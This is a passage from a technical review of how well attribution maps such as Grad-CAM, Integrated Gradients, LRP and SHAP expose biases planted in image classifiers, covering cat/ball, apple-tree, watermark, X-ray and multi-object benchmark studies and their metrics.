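Schaaf and colleagues used the settings and enlarged masks described earlier to score maps for the 288 validation pictures of cats and dogs and the 810 test pictures of fruit, but only where the network classified the picture correctly. All the scored cats had a ball and none of the dogs did. The comparison therefore leaves out dogs with a ball that the network misclassified as cats, the kind of error that would lead a developer to look at a map.

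### Attribution moves from the cat to the ball

In the reference networks, 0.7 to 0.9 of the attribution in cat pictures fell on the cat, and about 0.05 to 0.1 fell on the ball. In the biased networks, the cat's share (its RMA) was 0.2 to 0.5 and the ball's was 0.3 to 0.8. All four methods showed this shift. Because the reference networks saw the same ball in the same pictures, its colour and edges alone can't explain why the biased networks' maps mark it more. This is the study's best evidence that the maps respond to what a network has learned, although Clark and colleagues found the opposite with a watermark on pictures from the same Kaggle collection.

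The shift and the fall in accuracy were both larger for EfficientNet than for MobileNet, and Schaaf and colleagues conclude that MobileNet was less biased. With only two networks, though, the two measures had an even chance of agreeing by luck.

The researchers used Welch's t-test to check whether the shifts were statistically significant. The test compares two averages without assuming that the scores vary equally in both groups. Its p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the true averages were equal, and the researchers counted values up to 0.05 as significant. For the ball, p was 0.00 to two decimal places with every method, metric and network. The cat's RMA also fell significantly with every method and network. The change in the cat's RRA was not significant for Integrated Gradients on either network, or for LRP on MobileNet.

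These p-values treat each picture as separate evidence, but there was only one biased and one reference network of each design. Two networks trained on identical data from different random starting points can also produce somewhat different maps, and with hundreds of pictures even a small difference becomes statistically significant. Clark and colleagues guarded against this by training five networks on each of five random splits of the data. The ball's RMA rose so much that chance differences between networks are unlikely to be the cause. For smaller shifts, the p-values are weak evidence that the bias was responsible.

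Schaaf and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM has a high RMA and a low RRA because most of its attribution lies inside the boxes while its highest-scoring pixels lie outside. This can't fully explain a map with an RMA above 0.5. If the K highest-scoring pixels all lay outside a mask of K pixels, each would score at least as much as any pixel inside, so the mask could contain at most half of the total attribution.

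Tied zeros may be part of the explanation. Suppose a cat's box covers 60% of the picture, and Grad-CAM marks a patch inside it that covers 30% of the picture and scores every other pixel zero. The RMA is a perfect 1. But the patch fills only half of the top K, so the program has to fill the other half with pixels that score zero. The RRA can be anywhere from 0.5 to 1, depending on which of those pixels it picks.

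### Overwriting the ball

Schaaf and colleagues also computed AOPC over 100 steps to test whether the marked pixels affected the output. Each pair of numbers below gives the result for cats, then dogs. The random-order figure covers both classes together.

| Network | Grad-CAM | Score-CAM | Integrated Gradients | LRP | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased EfficientNet | 0.12 / 0.01 | 0.11 / 0.01 | 0.72 / 0.00 | 0.67 / 0.00 | 0.04 |
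| Biased MobileNet | 0.07 / 0.14 | 0.07 / 0.13 | 0.35 / 0.15 | 0.29 / 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Reference EfficientNet | 0.02 / 0.35 | 0.00 / 0.36 | 0.04 / 0.18 | 0.05 / 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Reference MobileNet | 0.03 / 0.39 | 0.02 / 0.34 | 0.02 / 0.50 | 0.02 / 0.50 | 0.17 |

For cats in the biased EfficientNet, Integrated Gradients and LRP did far better than Grad-CAM and Score-CAM. If the output for "cat" fell from 1 to 0 in a single drop, an AOPC of 0.72 would mean the drop came at about step 28, and an AOPC of 0.12 at about step 89.

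Grad-CAM's 0.12 may also be closer to random order than it looks. Dogs in this network scored almost zero with every method, so they probably did with random order too. If cats and dogs are equally common, random order's overall score of 0.04 would then mean about 0.08 for cats alone. In the biased MobileNet, Grad-CAM and Score-CAM average about 0.10 over the two classes, the same as random order.

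The most likely reason is low resolution. At the usual input size of 224 × 224 pixels, the last convolutional layer of both networks has 7 × 7 cells, each 32 pixels wide. A ball 40 pixels across would have an area of about 1.2 cells. *SVD-Fusion CAM* points out that no map can show detail finer than one cell of the layer it comes from. In its tests on photographs and brain scans, adding maps from finer layers raised the pointing-game score by 21 percentage points for the smallest objects and by 1 point for the largest.

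The reference EfficientNet's results on dogs fit this explanation. A dog usually fills much more of the picture than a ball, and Grad-CAM and Score-CAM scored about twice as high on dogs as Integrated Gradients and LRP. The reference MobileNet's results do not fit, because Integrated Gradients and LRP did better on dogs as well. Still, the EfficientNet results show that Schaaf and colleagues' statement that these two methods consistently have higher AOPC values is too strong.

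The enlarged mask may explain why Grad-CAM can do well on RMA but badly on AOPC. A round ball fills about 79% of a tight square box but only 52% of a box with 1.5 times the area. Attribution just beside the ball therefore raises the RMA, but overwriting those pixels, as AOPC does, leaves the ball intact.

The scores are more reliable for comparing methods on one network than for comparing networks. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) show in *Normalized AOPC* that the best possible AOPC depends on how a model uses its inputs. In one example, two models each compute a weighted sum of four inputs, all equal to 1. The weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first model and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second. Removing the inputs from largest weight to smallest gives the best possible AOPC, which is 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, because the second depends mostly on one input.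 Similarly, Integrated Gradients may score 0.72 on EfficientNet and 0.35 on MobileNet only because MobileNet relied less on the ball.

Edin and colleagues propose rescaling each score between the lowest and highest values that any removal order could give. For language models, they approximate these limits with a search that keeps only the most promising orders. Arras and colleagues note that an ideal perturbation test would include the best possible order as well as a random one, but Schaaf and colleagues used only the random one.

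### The puzzle of the dog pictures

In the biased EfficientNet, the maps for dog pictures mostly highlighted the dog, yet overwriting the highlighted pixels barely changed the output. Schaaf and colleagues thought this was because the network relied almost entirely on the ball.

That is too strong, because the network still recognised about half of the cats without a ball. More likely, "dog" was its default answer unless it found a ball or strong signs of a cat. Covering part of a dog with coloured noise adds neither, so the answer remains "dog".

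The reference networks show the reverse pattern. All four methods scored between 0.00 and 0.05 on cats and between 0.18 and 0.50 on dogs, so "cat" appears to have been the default label there. These networks had no ball in their training pictures, so an AOPC near zero for one of two classes does not by itself indicate a planted bias. The noise could also affect the scores if it happens to push a network toward one of the animals. Recording how each network labels pictures of pure noise would be an easy check.

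Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, show how a map can look sensible when the real cause is something absent from the picture. They trained a tiny network to separate images with a green pixel from images without one. Both kinds also contained 8 to 12 pixels of other colours, which gave no clue to the class. The network learned to raise the score for "no green pixel" in response to the other colours and lower it in response to green. On an image without green, Integrated Gradients highlighted the other pixels, because there was nothing else to highlight. A dog picture without a ball may be a similar case.

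Their remedy is to compute the map for a class on pictures from other classes. For the ball, this means computing the "dog" map on a cat picture and checking whether the ball has a negative score. Schaaf and colleagues would have missed a negative score because they squared the Integrated Gradients and LRP scores, which removes the sign, and Grad-CAM and Score-CAM discard negative values.

Hesse and colleagues also show that a network's reliance on a missing feature can matter in practice. They put a coloured patch on every harmless skin lesion in a training set and on none of the malignant ones. They then trained a network with a penalty for any attribution to the patch in the map for "harmless". The network still identified only 17% of malignant lesions with a patch, compared with 88% of those without one, because it had learned to treat a missing patch as a sign of malignancy. Extending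 the penalty to the map for "malignant" raised the 17% to 43%.

Based on the dog pictures, Schaaf and colleagues advise against judging attribution maps by eye or by a single metric, especially in industrial use. Fresz and colleagues, some of them at the same Fraunhofer institute, later reached a similar view after finding that no method did well on all of their measures. They recommend testing the exact combination of dataset, model and method that an evaluator plans to use. Using several metrics is safer than using one, but the evaluator still has to decide what it means when they disagree, which the fruit experiment shows can be hard.

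### Apples in front of apple trees

In the biased EfficientNet, the apple's RMA was about 50 percentage points lower than in the reference network, and its RRA was about 30 points lower. The MobileNet scores varied more from fruit to fruit, but the scores for apples again dropped clearly. The differences were significant for every method and metric except Grad-CAM's RRA on EfficientNet, where p was 0.07.

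The other fruits and the dogs provide a useful comparison, since none of them had a planted feature. If a method's maps respond specifically to the bias, they should change little for these classes. Counting the significant results in Schaaf and colleagues' tests gives the following:

| Method | Dogs, out of 4 tests | Four other fruits, out of 16 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 11 |
| Score-CAM | 0 | 10 |
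| Integrated Gradients | 2 | 3 |
| LRP | 0 | 1 |

Grad-CAM and Score-CAM maps often changed for fruits that had no planted bias, while LRP maps almost never did. Schaaf and colleagues suggest that the bias may have affected the other classes too. This is possible because a network that treats an apple tree as a sign of "apple" may treat a desk as a sign of "not apple". If so, some of the changes were correct, and the LRP maps failed to show them. No other fruit had a drop as clear as the apple's.

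The drop shows that attribution left the apple, but not that the maps would lead a viewer to the tree. Suppose an enlarged apple mask covers 30% of the picture and its RMA falls from 0.8 to 0.3. A map of pure noise would also score 0.3, so the drop could come from a map that marks the tree or from a meaningless one. Even a correct map would spread its attribution over leaves, branches and sky, and the viewer would have to work out that the common factor is an apple tree. Schaaf and colleagues did not test this with people. In the dog-breed study by Adebayo and colleagues, people shown Integrated Gradients maps rated a network that had learned to use backgrounds no worse than a normal one.

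Schaaf and colleagues treat the AOPC results as further support. For apples in the biased networks, every method scored between 0.01 and 0.07, below the 0.13 for random order. Scores were 0.47 to 0.59 for the other fruits and 0.49 to 0.85 for apples in the reference networks. The researchers conclude that the biased networks used the large background rather than small details, and that all four methods detected this.

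The first conclusion is reasonable, and the accuracy check supports it. The second does not follow, because a map that marks the wrong places also gets a low AOPC. With the dogs, Schaaf and colleagues took a low score as a warning that the marked pixels were irrelevant, but with the apples they took it as a sign that the maps had worked.

AOPC can't separate these two cases when the feature is this large. The 100 regions in Samek and colleagues' original procedure cover 15.7% of a picture. If the tree fills 80% of the picture, at least four-fifths of the tree is still visible at the end, and even a perfect map may score close to zero. Samek and colleagues caution that the evidence for a class may be spread out. They found that maps beat random order by much less on two scene datasets than on ImageNet, since a cluttered scene has evidence almost everywhere.

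The comparison with random order is also uncertain because 0.13 is an average over all five fruits. If random overwriting had no effect on apples and an average effect of 0.16 on the other four, the overall average would still be 0.13, so the maps may not be worse than random for apples.

A stronger test would replace the whole tree with a desk and keep the apple. If the maps are right, the "apple" output should fall most in the pictures where the maps put the most attribution on the background.

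### How far the results apply

The ball was an easy bias to find because it was a separate object with a clear outline, it appeared in every cat picture, and the networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, which includes several kinds of ball. Schaaf and colleagues did not vary how often the ball or the tree appeared, so their results may not hold for a feature like the copyright tag, which appeared in only some of the horse pictures.

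Each method also had only one setting, so Integrated Gradients might do better or worse with a baseline other than black, as might LRP with an ε other than 10. Squaring the scores probably raised the RMA of both. This matters for the fruit data, where Schaaf and colleagues found Integrated Gradients and LRP usually had the highest overlap scores and the most stable results. The AOPC results for the ball are less open to this objection because squaring doesn't change the order of the combined pixel scores, and because the gap between 0.72 and 0.12 is large.

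However, that gap comes from a single EfficientNet. Integrated Gradients and LRP led by less on MobileNet, and both designs are small networks, from 2017 and 2019. The study gives good reason to try Integrated Gradients or LRP alongside Grad-CAM for a small, sharply defined feature. It doesn't help in choosing a method for backgrounds, because neither of its two kinds of metric could show which method had marked the tree.

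## Biases that classifiers use and maps miss

Schaaf and colleagues' biased networks relied only partly on the ball and the apple tree, so it is unclear how much attribution a correct map would have given them. Other researchers trained classifiers, established more firmly that they used a particular feature, and measured how much of each map fell on that feature. Maps worked best when the feature was compact and visible. They often missed features that were thin, spread out or absent from the picture, and most methods got worse when a decision depended on several objects.

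### Edits to bird photographs

Zhou and colleagues used label reassignment to make a planted feature the only clue to the label. They wanted a task hard enough that high accuracy would seem impressive until someone found the artefact. They therefore trained a network on an existing set of bird photographs, picked the four pairs of species it confused most, and collected 1,200 new photographs of each species from Flickr. Each test classifier was a ResNet-34 trained from scratch on 1,000 photographs each of two species. One of the two reassigned classes had one of five planted features, such as a watermark or a band of noise.

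For the roughly 70 classifiers that passed the accuracy check, nearly 100% of the attribution should lie in the joint effective region. None of the methods tested (gradient maps, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently came close to that figure. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution in regions that covered an average of 40% of the picture, but its score depended strongly on the type of edit.

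A map of random noise would score 40% on such regions, so SHAP's score was about halfway between that of noise and that of a perfect map. A pixel inside the region received about 3.3 times as much attribution as a pixel outside.

A small feature can stand out in a map even when it holds a low percentage of the attribution. If a watermark covers 5% of a picture and its pixels score 20 times as high as the rest, the watermark holds only 51% of the attribution, yet a viewer would see it at once. A feature that covers 40% of the picture and scores 3.3 times as high as the rest is much harder to notice. Zhou and colleagues did not show the maps to people, so their percentages measure how much misleading attribution a map contains, not how many biases a person would overlook.

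This test included only one of the four methods that Schaaf and colleagues compared, Grad-CAM. Averaging the gradients can't explain Grad-CAM's poor results, because it loses nothing in a ResNet-34. The coarse grid remains a problem, with 7 × 7 cells for a 224 × 224 pixel picture.

The SHAP results are indirect evidence about Integrated Gradients. The version that Zhou and colleagues used, GradientSHAP, averages gradients at points between the picture and other pictures drawn at random, in this case from the test set. It therefore resembles Integrated Gradients with many realistic baselines. Integrated Gradients with a single black baseline would probably do worse on their watermark, which has white letters and black digits, because the digits would get no attribution.

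### Features that are absent

The maps often marked the watermark's location better when the watermark was present than when it was missing. In these experiments, a missing watermark is as informative as a visible one, since only one class has it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network detects the watermark as an object and predicts the other class when it finds none. If so, the empty area where the watermark would be triggers nothing that a map could trace. Methods that hide parts of the image, such as LIME, are also limited because they can test the effect of removing a watermark but not of adding one.

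As a result, maps may mislead people about the reason for a negative prediction. Suppose a cancer classifier labels an X-ray "healthy" because the image lacks the cancer centre's timestamp. The map would probably highlight some part of the lungs, and a doctor might think the prediction was based on the lungs.

A map can mark the absence of a feature more easily when that feature always appears in the same place. In an example from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a classifier learned that a white square in the corner means "automobile". The table shows how often the highest-scoring pixel of a map fell on that spot.

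| Pictures | Gradient map | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| with the square | 96% | 100% |
| without the square | 56% | 92% |

Both methods did worse without the square, but Grad-CAM only slightly. The textbook's conclusion that Grad-CAM is the more trustworthy detector when the shortcut isn't visible is too strong, because it rests on one square that always occupies the same corner, whereas Zhou and colleagues moved their watermark around within a region. Even when a map correctly peaks in an empty corner, the viewer has to guess what the classifier learned to detect there.

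A feature that is missing from the test picture can still be visible in the training pictures. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) link a prediction to particular regions of particular training pictures. They report that this revealed shortcuts based on a planted patch that conventional attribution methods missed. The method requires access to the training pictures.

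### Faint features and growing reliance

Zhou and colleagues also computed maps at intermediate stages of training. As a classifier's accuracy rises from chance towards 100%, it must rely more on the planted feature, so the attribution to it should rise too. SHAP showed this rise most consistently, but only for watermarks. For the other methods and features, the rise was slight or noisy.

When the share of attribution on a feature hardly changes as a network goes from ignoring the feature to depending on it, an evaluator can't expect a clear difference in attribution between a trained biased model and a trained reference model. The maps may already mark the feature early in training because it is conspicuous.

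In another 100 runs, the researchers varied how visible each edit was but kept its region the same. For example, the watermark's font size ranged from 7 to 15 pixels, and the share of noisy pixels in the band ranged from 2% to 10%. If the classifier uses the feature, a good method should mark it equally well at every level of visibility. SHAP marked larger watermarks better than small ones, while the other combinations of method and edit showed no consistent trend. This limits SHAP's usefulness, because people can usually find a conspicuous watermark without a map.

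In a last experiment, Zhou and colleagues made the bird itself informative again by raising r, the probability of keeping the original label, from 0.5 to 1.0, and trained 120 classifiers. When r is above 0.5, no single share of attribution is correct, so they derived a lower limit from the *Shapley value*. This rule from game theory, on which SHAP is based, divides a joint result among players by their average contributions.

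Here the players are the planted region M and the rest of the picture O, and the result is the accuracy a. With two players, M's value is

v(M) = ½ [a(M) − a(nothing)] + ½ [a(M and O) − a(O)]

Without any information, accuracy is 0.5. A perfect classifier reaches 1 with M alone or with both, and O alone gives at most r. So v(M) is at least ½ × 0.5 + ½ × (1 − r) = 0.75 − r/2. The two values add up to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so M's share of the total is at least

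(0.75 − r/2) / 0.5 = 1.5 − r

All of the attribution should be on the planted region at r = 0.5, at least 70% at r = 0.8, and at least 50% at r = 1.

For watermarks, SHAP's share clearly fell as r rose. The gradient map stayed close to the predicted range, but only for pictures with a watermark. Neither pattern appeared for the other features, even though SHAP is meant to approximate Shapley values. This is weaker evidence against the maps than the results at r = 0.5, because it depends on the Shapley value being the right measure. The formula also divides up accuracy over a whole dataset, while a map divides up the class score for one picture.

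Zhou and colleagues recommend testing a method before trusting it, by training a classifier that must use a known feature and checking that the maps highlight it. Combining many maps may also help with weak signals. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) summarises maps by the kind of object or surface they mark. On pictures derived from ImageNet, these summaries revealed planted shortcuts that appeared in only a small fraction of the pictures and barely affected accuracy.

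### Tags, lines and occlusions in X-rays

The size and shape of a feature mattered in chest X-ray experiments by Sun and colleagues, who trained standard ResNet50 classifiers to recognise an enlarged heart. In each run, they added a tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted occlusion to between 0% and 100% of the X-rays with the disease and left the other X-rays unchanged. The test X-rays contained the feature at the same rate, so accuracy rose with the bias and was almost perfect at 100%.

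Besides confounder sensitivity, which counts how much of the feature lies in the top tenth of the map, they measured whether a map changes when the prediction does. They computed one map for an X-ray with the feature and one for the same X-ray without it, and compared the two by *normalised cross-correlation* (NCC):

NCC(A, B) = (1/N) Σ (Aₚ − Ā)(Bₚ − B̄) / (σ_A σ_B), summed over all N pixels p

Here Ā and B̄ are the mean scores of the two maps, and σ_A and σ_B are their standard deviations. NCC is 1 for two maps with the same pattern and about 0 for two unrelated maps. The researchers used at most 100 X-rays per test, all with predictions that changed when they added the feature. For a good method, NCC should be high when the planted share is 0% and fall as that share rises.

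Suppose a picture has 16 pixels, with 4 on the tag and 4 on the heart. With the tag present, a map gives 2 to each tag pixel, 1 to each heart pixel and 0 to the rest. Without the tag, the heart pixels stay at 1 and all the others are 0. The NCC between the two maps is 0.17, which is low because the map changed a great deal. If a map marks only the heart both times, the NCC is 1, even though the prediction changed.

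NCC can be low even if the map changed in the wrong place. Two maps of random noise would score about 0, better than the sensible map's 0.17. NCC is therefore useful only alongside a metric that checks location and a comparison with the 0% classifier. That comparison has the same flaw here as it does for confounder sensitivity. Some results are also missing at 100%, where the bias in the data was strongest, because no X-ray met the condition that its prediction must change.

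Of the five methods for ordinary networks, SHAP came closest to the ideal on both metrics. It found tags extremely well but struggled with the bright lines. LIME and Gifsplanation, which alters an X-ray to change the prediction and marks the difference, fell behind SHAP, and Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation did poorly.

Sun and colleagues attribute this to how SHAP hides parts of an image. The version they used, the partition explainer, covers whole patches and records how the output changes. A tag is small enough to fit inside a patch, so covering that patch removes the tag and little else. A line 2 pixels wide that crosses seven patches of 32 × 32 pixels fills about 6% of each. Covering one patch leaves six-sevenths of the line visible, so the output may hardly change, and any change could equally come from the lung tissue under the patch.

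Thin lines are also difficult for Grad-CAM. The cells of ResNet50's last feature maps are 32 pixels wide, so two lines in separate columns of a 224 × 224 pixel image would highlight 29% of the map, but confounder sensitivity counts only the top 10%. A large occlusion suits a coarse map better, but a method that marks only a few sharp points would miss most of it, so no single level of detail suits all three features.

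These studies also used two different algorithms called SHAP. Zhou and colleagues used a version based on gradients, and Sun and colleagues used one based on covering patches. Both found that SHAP did best, but because the algorithms differ, neither result replicates the other. Nor does either result transfer directly to Integrated Gradients, LRP or Score-CAM, which Sun and colleagues did not test.

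### A network that draws its own maps

Attri-Net, a classifier that builds a map and then bases its prediction on it, had the best overall results in the X-ray study. It was the only method that marked the bright lines in a way people could interpret. SHAP tended to mark only the planted feature, while Attri-Net also marked signs of an enlarged heart. Both methods could be right, since Attri-Net and the ResNet50 are different classifiers and may have learned different rules.

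Sun, Woerner and colleagues (2024), in *Attri-Net*, describe how it works:

1. A generator network produces a map of changes that, added to the X-ray, should make the disease disappear.
2. A second network tries to tell the altered X-rays from real ones without the disease, which forces the generator to make convincing changes.
3. A simple linear classifier averages the map over blocks of 32 × 32 pixels, multiplies each average by a learned weight and adds up the results to make the prediction.

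The products in step 3 show exactly how each block contributed to the prediction. Training also produces an average map for each class, which gives a view of the whole model. When the researchers added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to X-rays with an enlarged heart, the average maps and weights showed that Attri-Net had learned to use the text. On the same collection of X-rays, Attri-Net performed nearly as well as a ResNet50, with an AUROC of 0.873 compared with 0.875.

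Attri-Net may have had an advantage in the planted-feature tests. Tags appeared only on X-rays with the disease, so the generator had to erase them to make its altered X-rays convincing. The map therefore tends to show any difference between the classes, including a dataset bias. But the generator is itself a deep network and could in principle react to a tag by drawing changes over the heart. The research group that ran the comparison also developed Attri-Net, and other groups have less reason to favour it. Attri-Net also cannot be used to examine an already trained classifier, because it replaces that classifier.

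### Decisions that depend on several objects

A classifier may use a tag only when the rest of the picture isn't enough to determine the class. Kim and colleagues built a benchmark called SMERF to test such cases. Its TextBox pictures are 64 × 64 pixels, with up to three white objects placed randomly on a black background: a letter (A or B), a large box (10 × 10 pixels) and a small box (4 × 4). Twelve combinations are possible. The researchers could teach a network a particular rule by choosing the label for each combination.

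Two of the rules are simple. In one, the label depends on whether there is a large box, and in the other, on whether the letter is A or B. The remaining five involve several objects. For example, one requires both boxes, and another bases the label on the small box if a large box is present and on the letter if not.

The main score is the share of attribution that falls on the objects that matter for the picture, which is the same idea as RMA. Kim and colleagues count a score above 0.5 as a success. This threshold is lenient for such clean pictures, but it is far above chance because the large box covers only 2.4% of the area. The ten methods they tested, some in several versions, include DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference picture; DeepSHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values; and Deconvnet, a relative of Guided Backpropagation.

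| Methods | Simple rules, average | Rules with several objects, average |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, LRP, DeepLIFT | above 0.5 | just about 0.5 |
| Grad-CAM, DeepSHAP | above 0.5 | below 0.5, after a larger fall |
| gradient, SmoothGrad, Deconvnet, Guided Backpropagation | below 0.5 | still low |

The averages hide failures on some combinations. Even with the simple rules, every method gave the relevant object a smaller share when an irrelevant object was also in the picture. One version of DeepLIFT was the only method that succeeded on every combination for both simple rules. For the rules with several objects, only LRP-epsilon succeeded on every combination, and only for the rule that requires both boxes.

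Much of the error comes from objects that would matter in a different picture. For example, one rule uses the letter only if there is no large box. In a picture with a large box, the letter B and no small box, the letter therefore has no influence on the label. Most methods still put more attribution on the letter than on the box, and 13 of the 15 versions did worst on this combination.

A calculation with Integrated Gradients shows how this can happen. Let t = 1 if the letter B is present and b = 1 if the large box is present, and suppose the output is t × (1 − b). With both present, the output is 0, and removing the letter would leave it at 0. On the path from a baseline where both are 0, the gradient for t is 1 − b, which falls from 1 to 0 and averages ½. The gradient for b is −t, which falls from 0 to −1 and averages −½. The letter therefore gets an attribution of ½ and the box gets −½.

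These scores add up to the total change of 0, as completeness requires. But if the program takes absolute values, half of the attribution falls on a letter that has no effect in this picture, and if it keeps only positive scores, all of the attribution does. Either way, someone who wants to know whether the classifier relies on the letter here would get the wrong answer. One can still defend the result because the letter would matter without the box, and the path passes through fainter versions of the box.

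The maps from Integrated Gradients, one of the best methods in the researchers' test, highlighted nearly every object under every rule, so a viewer could not tell from them which rule a network had learned. Similarly, a map could mark both a hospital tag and the bones without showing whether the classifier always uses the tag or only when the bones are unclear.

The black background probably raises the scores of some methods. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline and LRP with the epsilon rule give black pixels no attribution, so all of it automatically goes to the few white objects. Kim and colleagues repeated the tests with photographs of baseball stadiums behind the objects. Each method's lowest scores then fell well below 0.5, even on the simple rules. The methods again did worse on the rules with several objects when Kim and colleagues replaced their small network with AlexNet and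 VGG16, and when they used networks trained to resist deliberately misleading changes to the picture.

### One object in a crowded scene

In CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark by Arras and colleagues, a network receives a rendered scene and a question that determines which object matters, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" Each of the 10,000 scenes has 3 to 10 objects, which often overlap. The 39,761 simple questions concern one object each, and the 100,000 complex ones include counting, comparisons and spatial relations. A scene can have several questions, so a method that always marks the most conspicuous object will fail.

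The network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. The table gives average scores for six of the methods on correctly answered questions, using each method's best settings. A large target covers more than 1,000 of the 16,384 pixels. For the complex questions, the mask contains only the objects that the question singles out, and counting questions are left out.

| Method | RMA, simple | RRA, simple | RMA, simple, large target | RMA, complex | RMA, simple, all objects as mask |
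|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.32 |

LRP scores 0.14 higher than Integrated Gradients when the mask covers only the target object, but the two score the same when it covers every object in the scene. Both assign almost no attribution to the background. The gap comes entirely from the other objects, which receive 26% of the attribution under Integrated Gradients and only 11% under LRP.

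That is an error only if the network doesn't use those objects. It may have to rule them out to find the tiny cyan sphere, and a correct map could then mark them too. Arras and colleagues checked their assumption with questions about colour, which the network can answer only by looking at the object itself. The scores hardly changed, at 0.87 for LRP and 0.70 for Integrated Gradients. This confirms that the network uses the target, but it may still use the other objects as well.

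Grad-CAM scored very low, partly because of target size. For half of the simple questions, no more than about 1% of its top-ranked pixels fell on the target, but its average RRA rose from 0.17 to 0.55 for large targets. The network's design may also have lowered its score. The network compares pairs of positions in the last feature maps, so a feature map can matter in one place and not in another, and Grad-CAM averages out this difference. Its score of 0.09 is therefore a poor guide to how it would perform on an ordinary ResNet.

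LRP's lead also depends on which rules it uses. The epsilon rule failed on the CLEVR images but was among the best methods on TextBox. It can assign relevance to the grey surface behind the CLEVR objects, but not to TextBox's black background. Wojciech Samek, one of the three researchers, also helped to develop LRP.

CLEVR-XAI can show whether a method finds a small decisive object among similar ones, and a method that fails at this will probably also fail to isolate a small tag. But the scoring assumes that the network bases its answers on the correct objects, so a map would lose points for marking a shadow even if the network used it. A high score therefore can't establish that a method would expose a dataset bias.

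### Score-CAM and vision transformers

None of these four studies includes Score-CAM, and all of them use convolutional networks. Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which split a picture into patches and combine information from all of them.

Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, tested 13 methods, including Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, on eight networks, some convolutional and some transformers. Rankings of the methods on convolutional networks did not reliably carry over to transformers. Grad-CAM and a variant of it scored highest at locating objects on convolutional networks and most transformers when the masks were boxes. Tests with masks that followed the objects' outlines showed that this advantage came largely from the boxes. These results are a reason to distrust the older rankings for transformers, but they don't provide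 a new ranking for bias detection because the study did not plant a bias.

In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) included Score-CAM and Integrated Gradients in tests on three convolutional networks and a transformer. They placed six kinds of geometric shape on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books and trained the networks to name the shape. All six kinds appeared on the same backgrounds, so the background could not serve as a shortcut, and the networks reached about 99% accuracy, so they very likely used the shape. The researchers mainly wanted to learn which metrics agree with the known masks. A bias test would instead tie certain backgrounds to certain shapes and check whether Score-CAM's maps moved from the shape to the background.

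## Attribution to features the classifier does not rely on

Maps can also mark a feature that has little effect on the classifier's decisions. Clark and colleagues tested for this with the watermarked cat and dog images described earlier. Five attribution methods marked the watermark almost as strongly in networks that had no reason to use it as in networks that had learned it as a shortcut. If this holds more widely, a bright patch on a watermark, like the one that exposed the horse classifier, is weak evidence that a classifier has learned to use the watermark.

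### One watermark, three kinds of training

The networks differed only in their training pictures. The pale watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in one training set, on half of each in another, and on none in the third. The fall in AUROC from 0.92 to 0.79 described earlier shows that the networks trained on the first set relied on the watermark.

Clark and colleagues made a watermarked copy of each of 1,440 test pictures and computed maps for both versions. They took the absolute value of every score, averaged the colour channels and calculated RIW, whose chance level is 1. They also calculated RIW for two substitutes for the maps that do not use the network: the picture's own pixel values and the output of a *Laplace filter*, which detects edges by comparing each pixel with its four neighbours.

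The first three columns below give the mean RIW on watermarked pictures, averaged over cats and dogs. The last two give the share of the variation in RIW associated with the presence of the watermark (over all three settings) and with whether training was tied or balanced.

| Method | Tied | Balanced | Absent | Watermark present | Tied or balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvnet | 1.37 | 1.29 | 1.77 | 45% | 2% |
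| Integrated Gradients | 1.85 | 1.68 | 2.38 | 64% | 2% |
| GradientSHAP | 1.83 | 1.67 | 2.32 | 63% | 2% |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 1.91 | 1.71 | 2.25 | 67% | 3% |
| LRP, alpha-beta rule | 2.03 | 1.70 | 3.03 | 54% | 3% |
| Laplace filter | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.69 | 39% | 0% |
| Pixel values | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 51% | 0% |

On the same pictures without the watermark, the five methods gave that area an RIW between 0.98 and 1.24. Adding the watermark raised RIW to around 2 in all three settings, while correlating it with the class added only about 0.1 to 0.3. The maps highlighted the watermark most for networks trained without it, so anyone comparing the three kinds of network by their maps would identify the wrong one as biased. Placing the watermark at random positions gave similar results.

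The 2% and 3% somewhat understate the effect of training because the calculation pools pictures with and without the watermark, and most of the variation comes from that difference. The published means and standard errors imply that, among watermarked pictures, whether training was tied or balanced accounts for roughly 10% to 20% of the variation, with LRP's alpha-beta rule at the upper end. The maps contain some information about what the networks learned, but an evaluator would need a reference model and many pictures to extract it.

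### Five explanations

Clark and colleagues set out five possible reasons for attribution to a watermark before looking at the scores.

| Explanation | Expected result | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| it predicts the label | tied networks far above the other two | slightly above balanced, below absent |
| the network uses it to remove interference (suppression) | balanced well above absent | the reverse |
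| it is new to the network | high RIW only in the absent setting | highest there, but high in all three |
| it is visually salient | high RIW wherever the watermark is visible, with small differences between settings | mostly as expected, but absent stands out |
| something else, or several of these | no single pattern | possible |

They conclude that salience, meaning high brightness or strong local contrast, is the main cause, and that novelty and the link to the label may also contribute. The edge filter results support this conclusion. The filter's RIW of 1.69 is almost the same as that of four of the five methods in the balanced networks, and its output looks much like their maps. But two maps can have the same average over an area and still differ in pattern, so a pixel-by-pixel correlation would be a stronger test.

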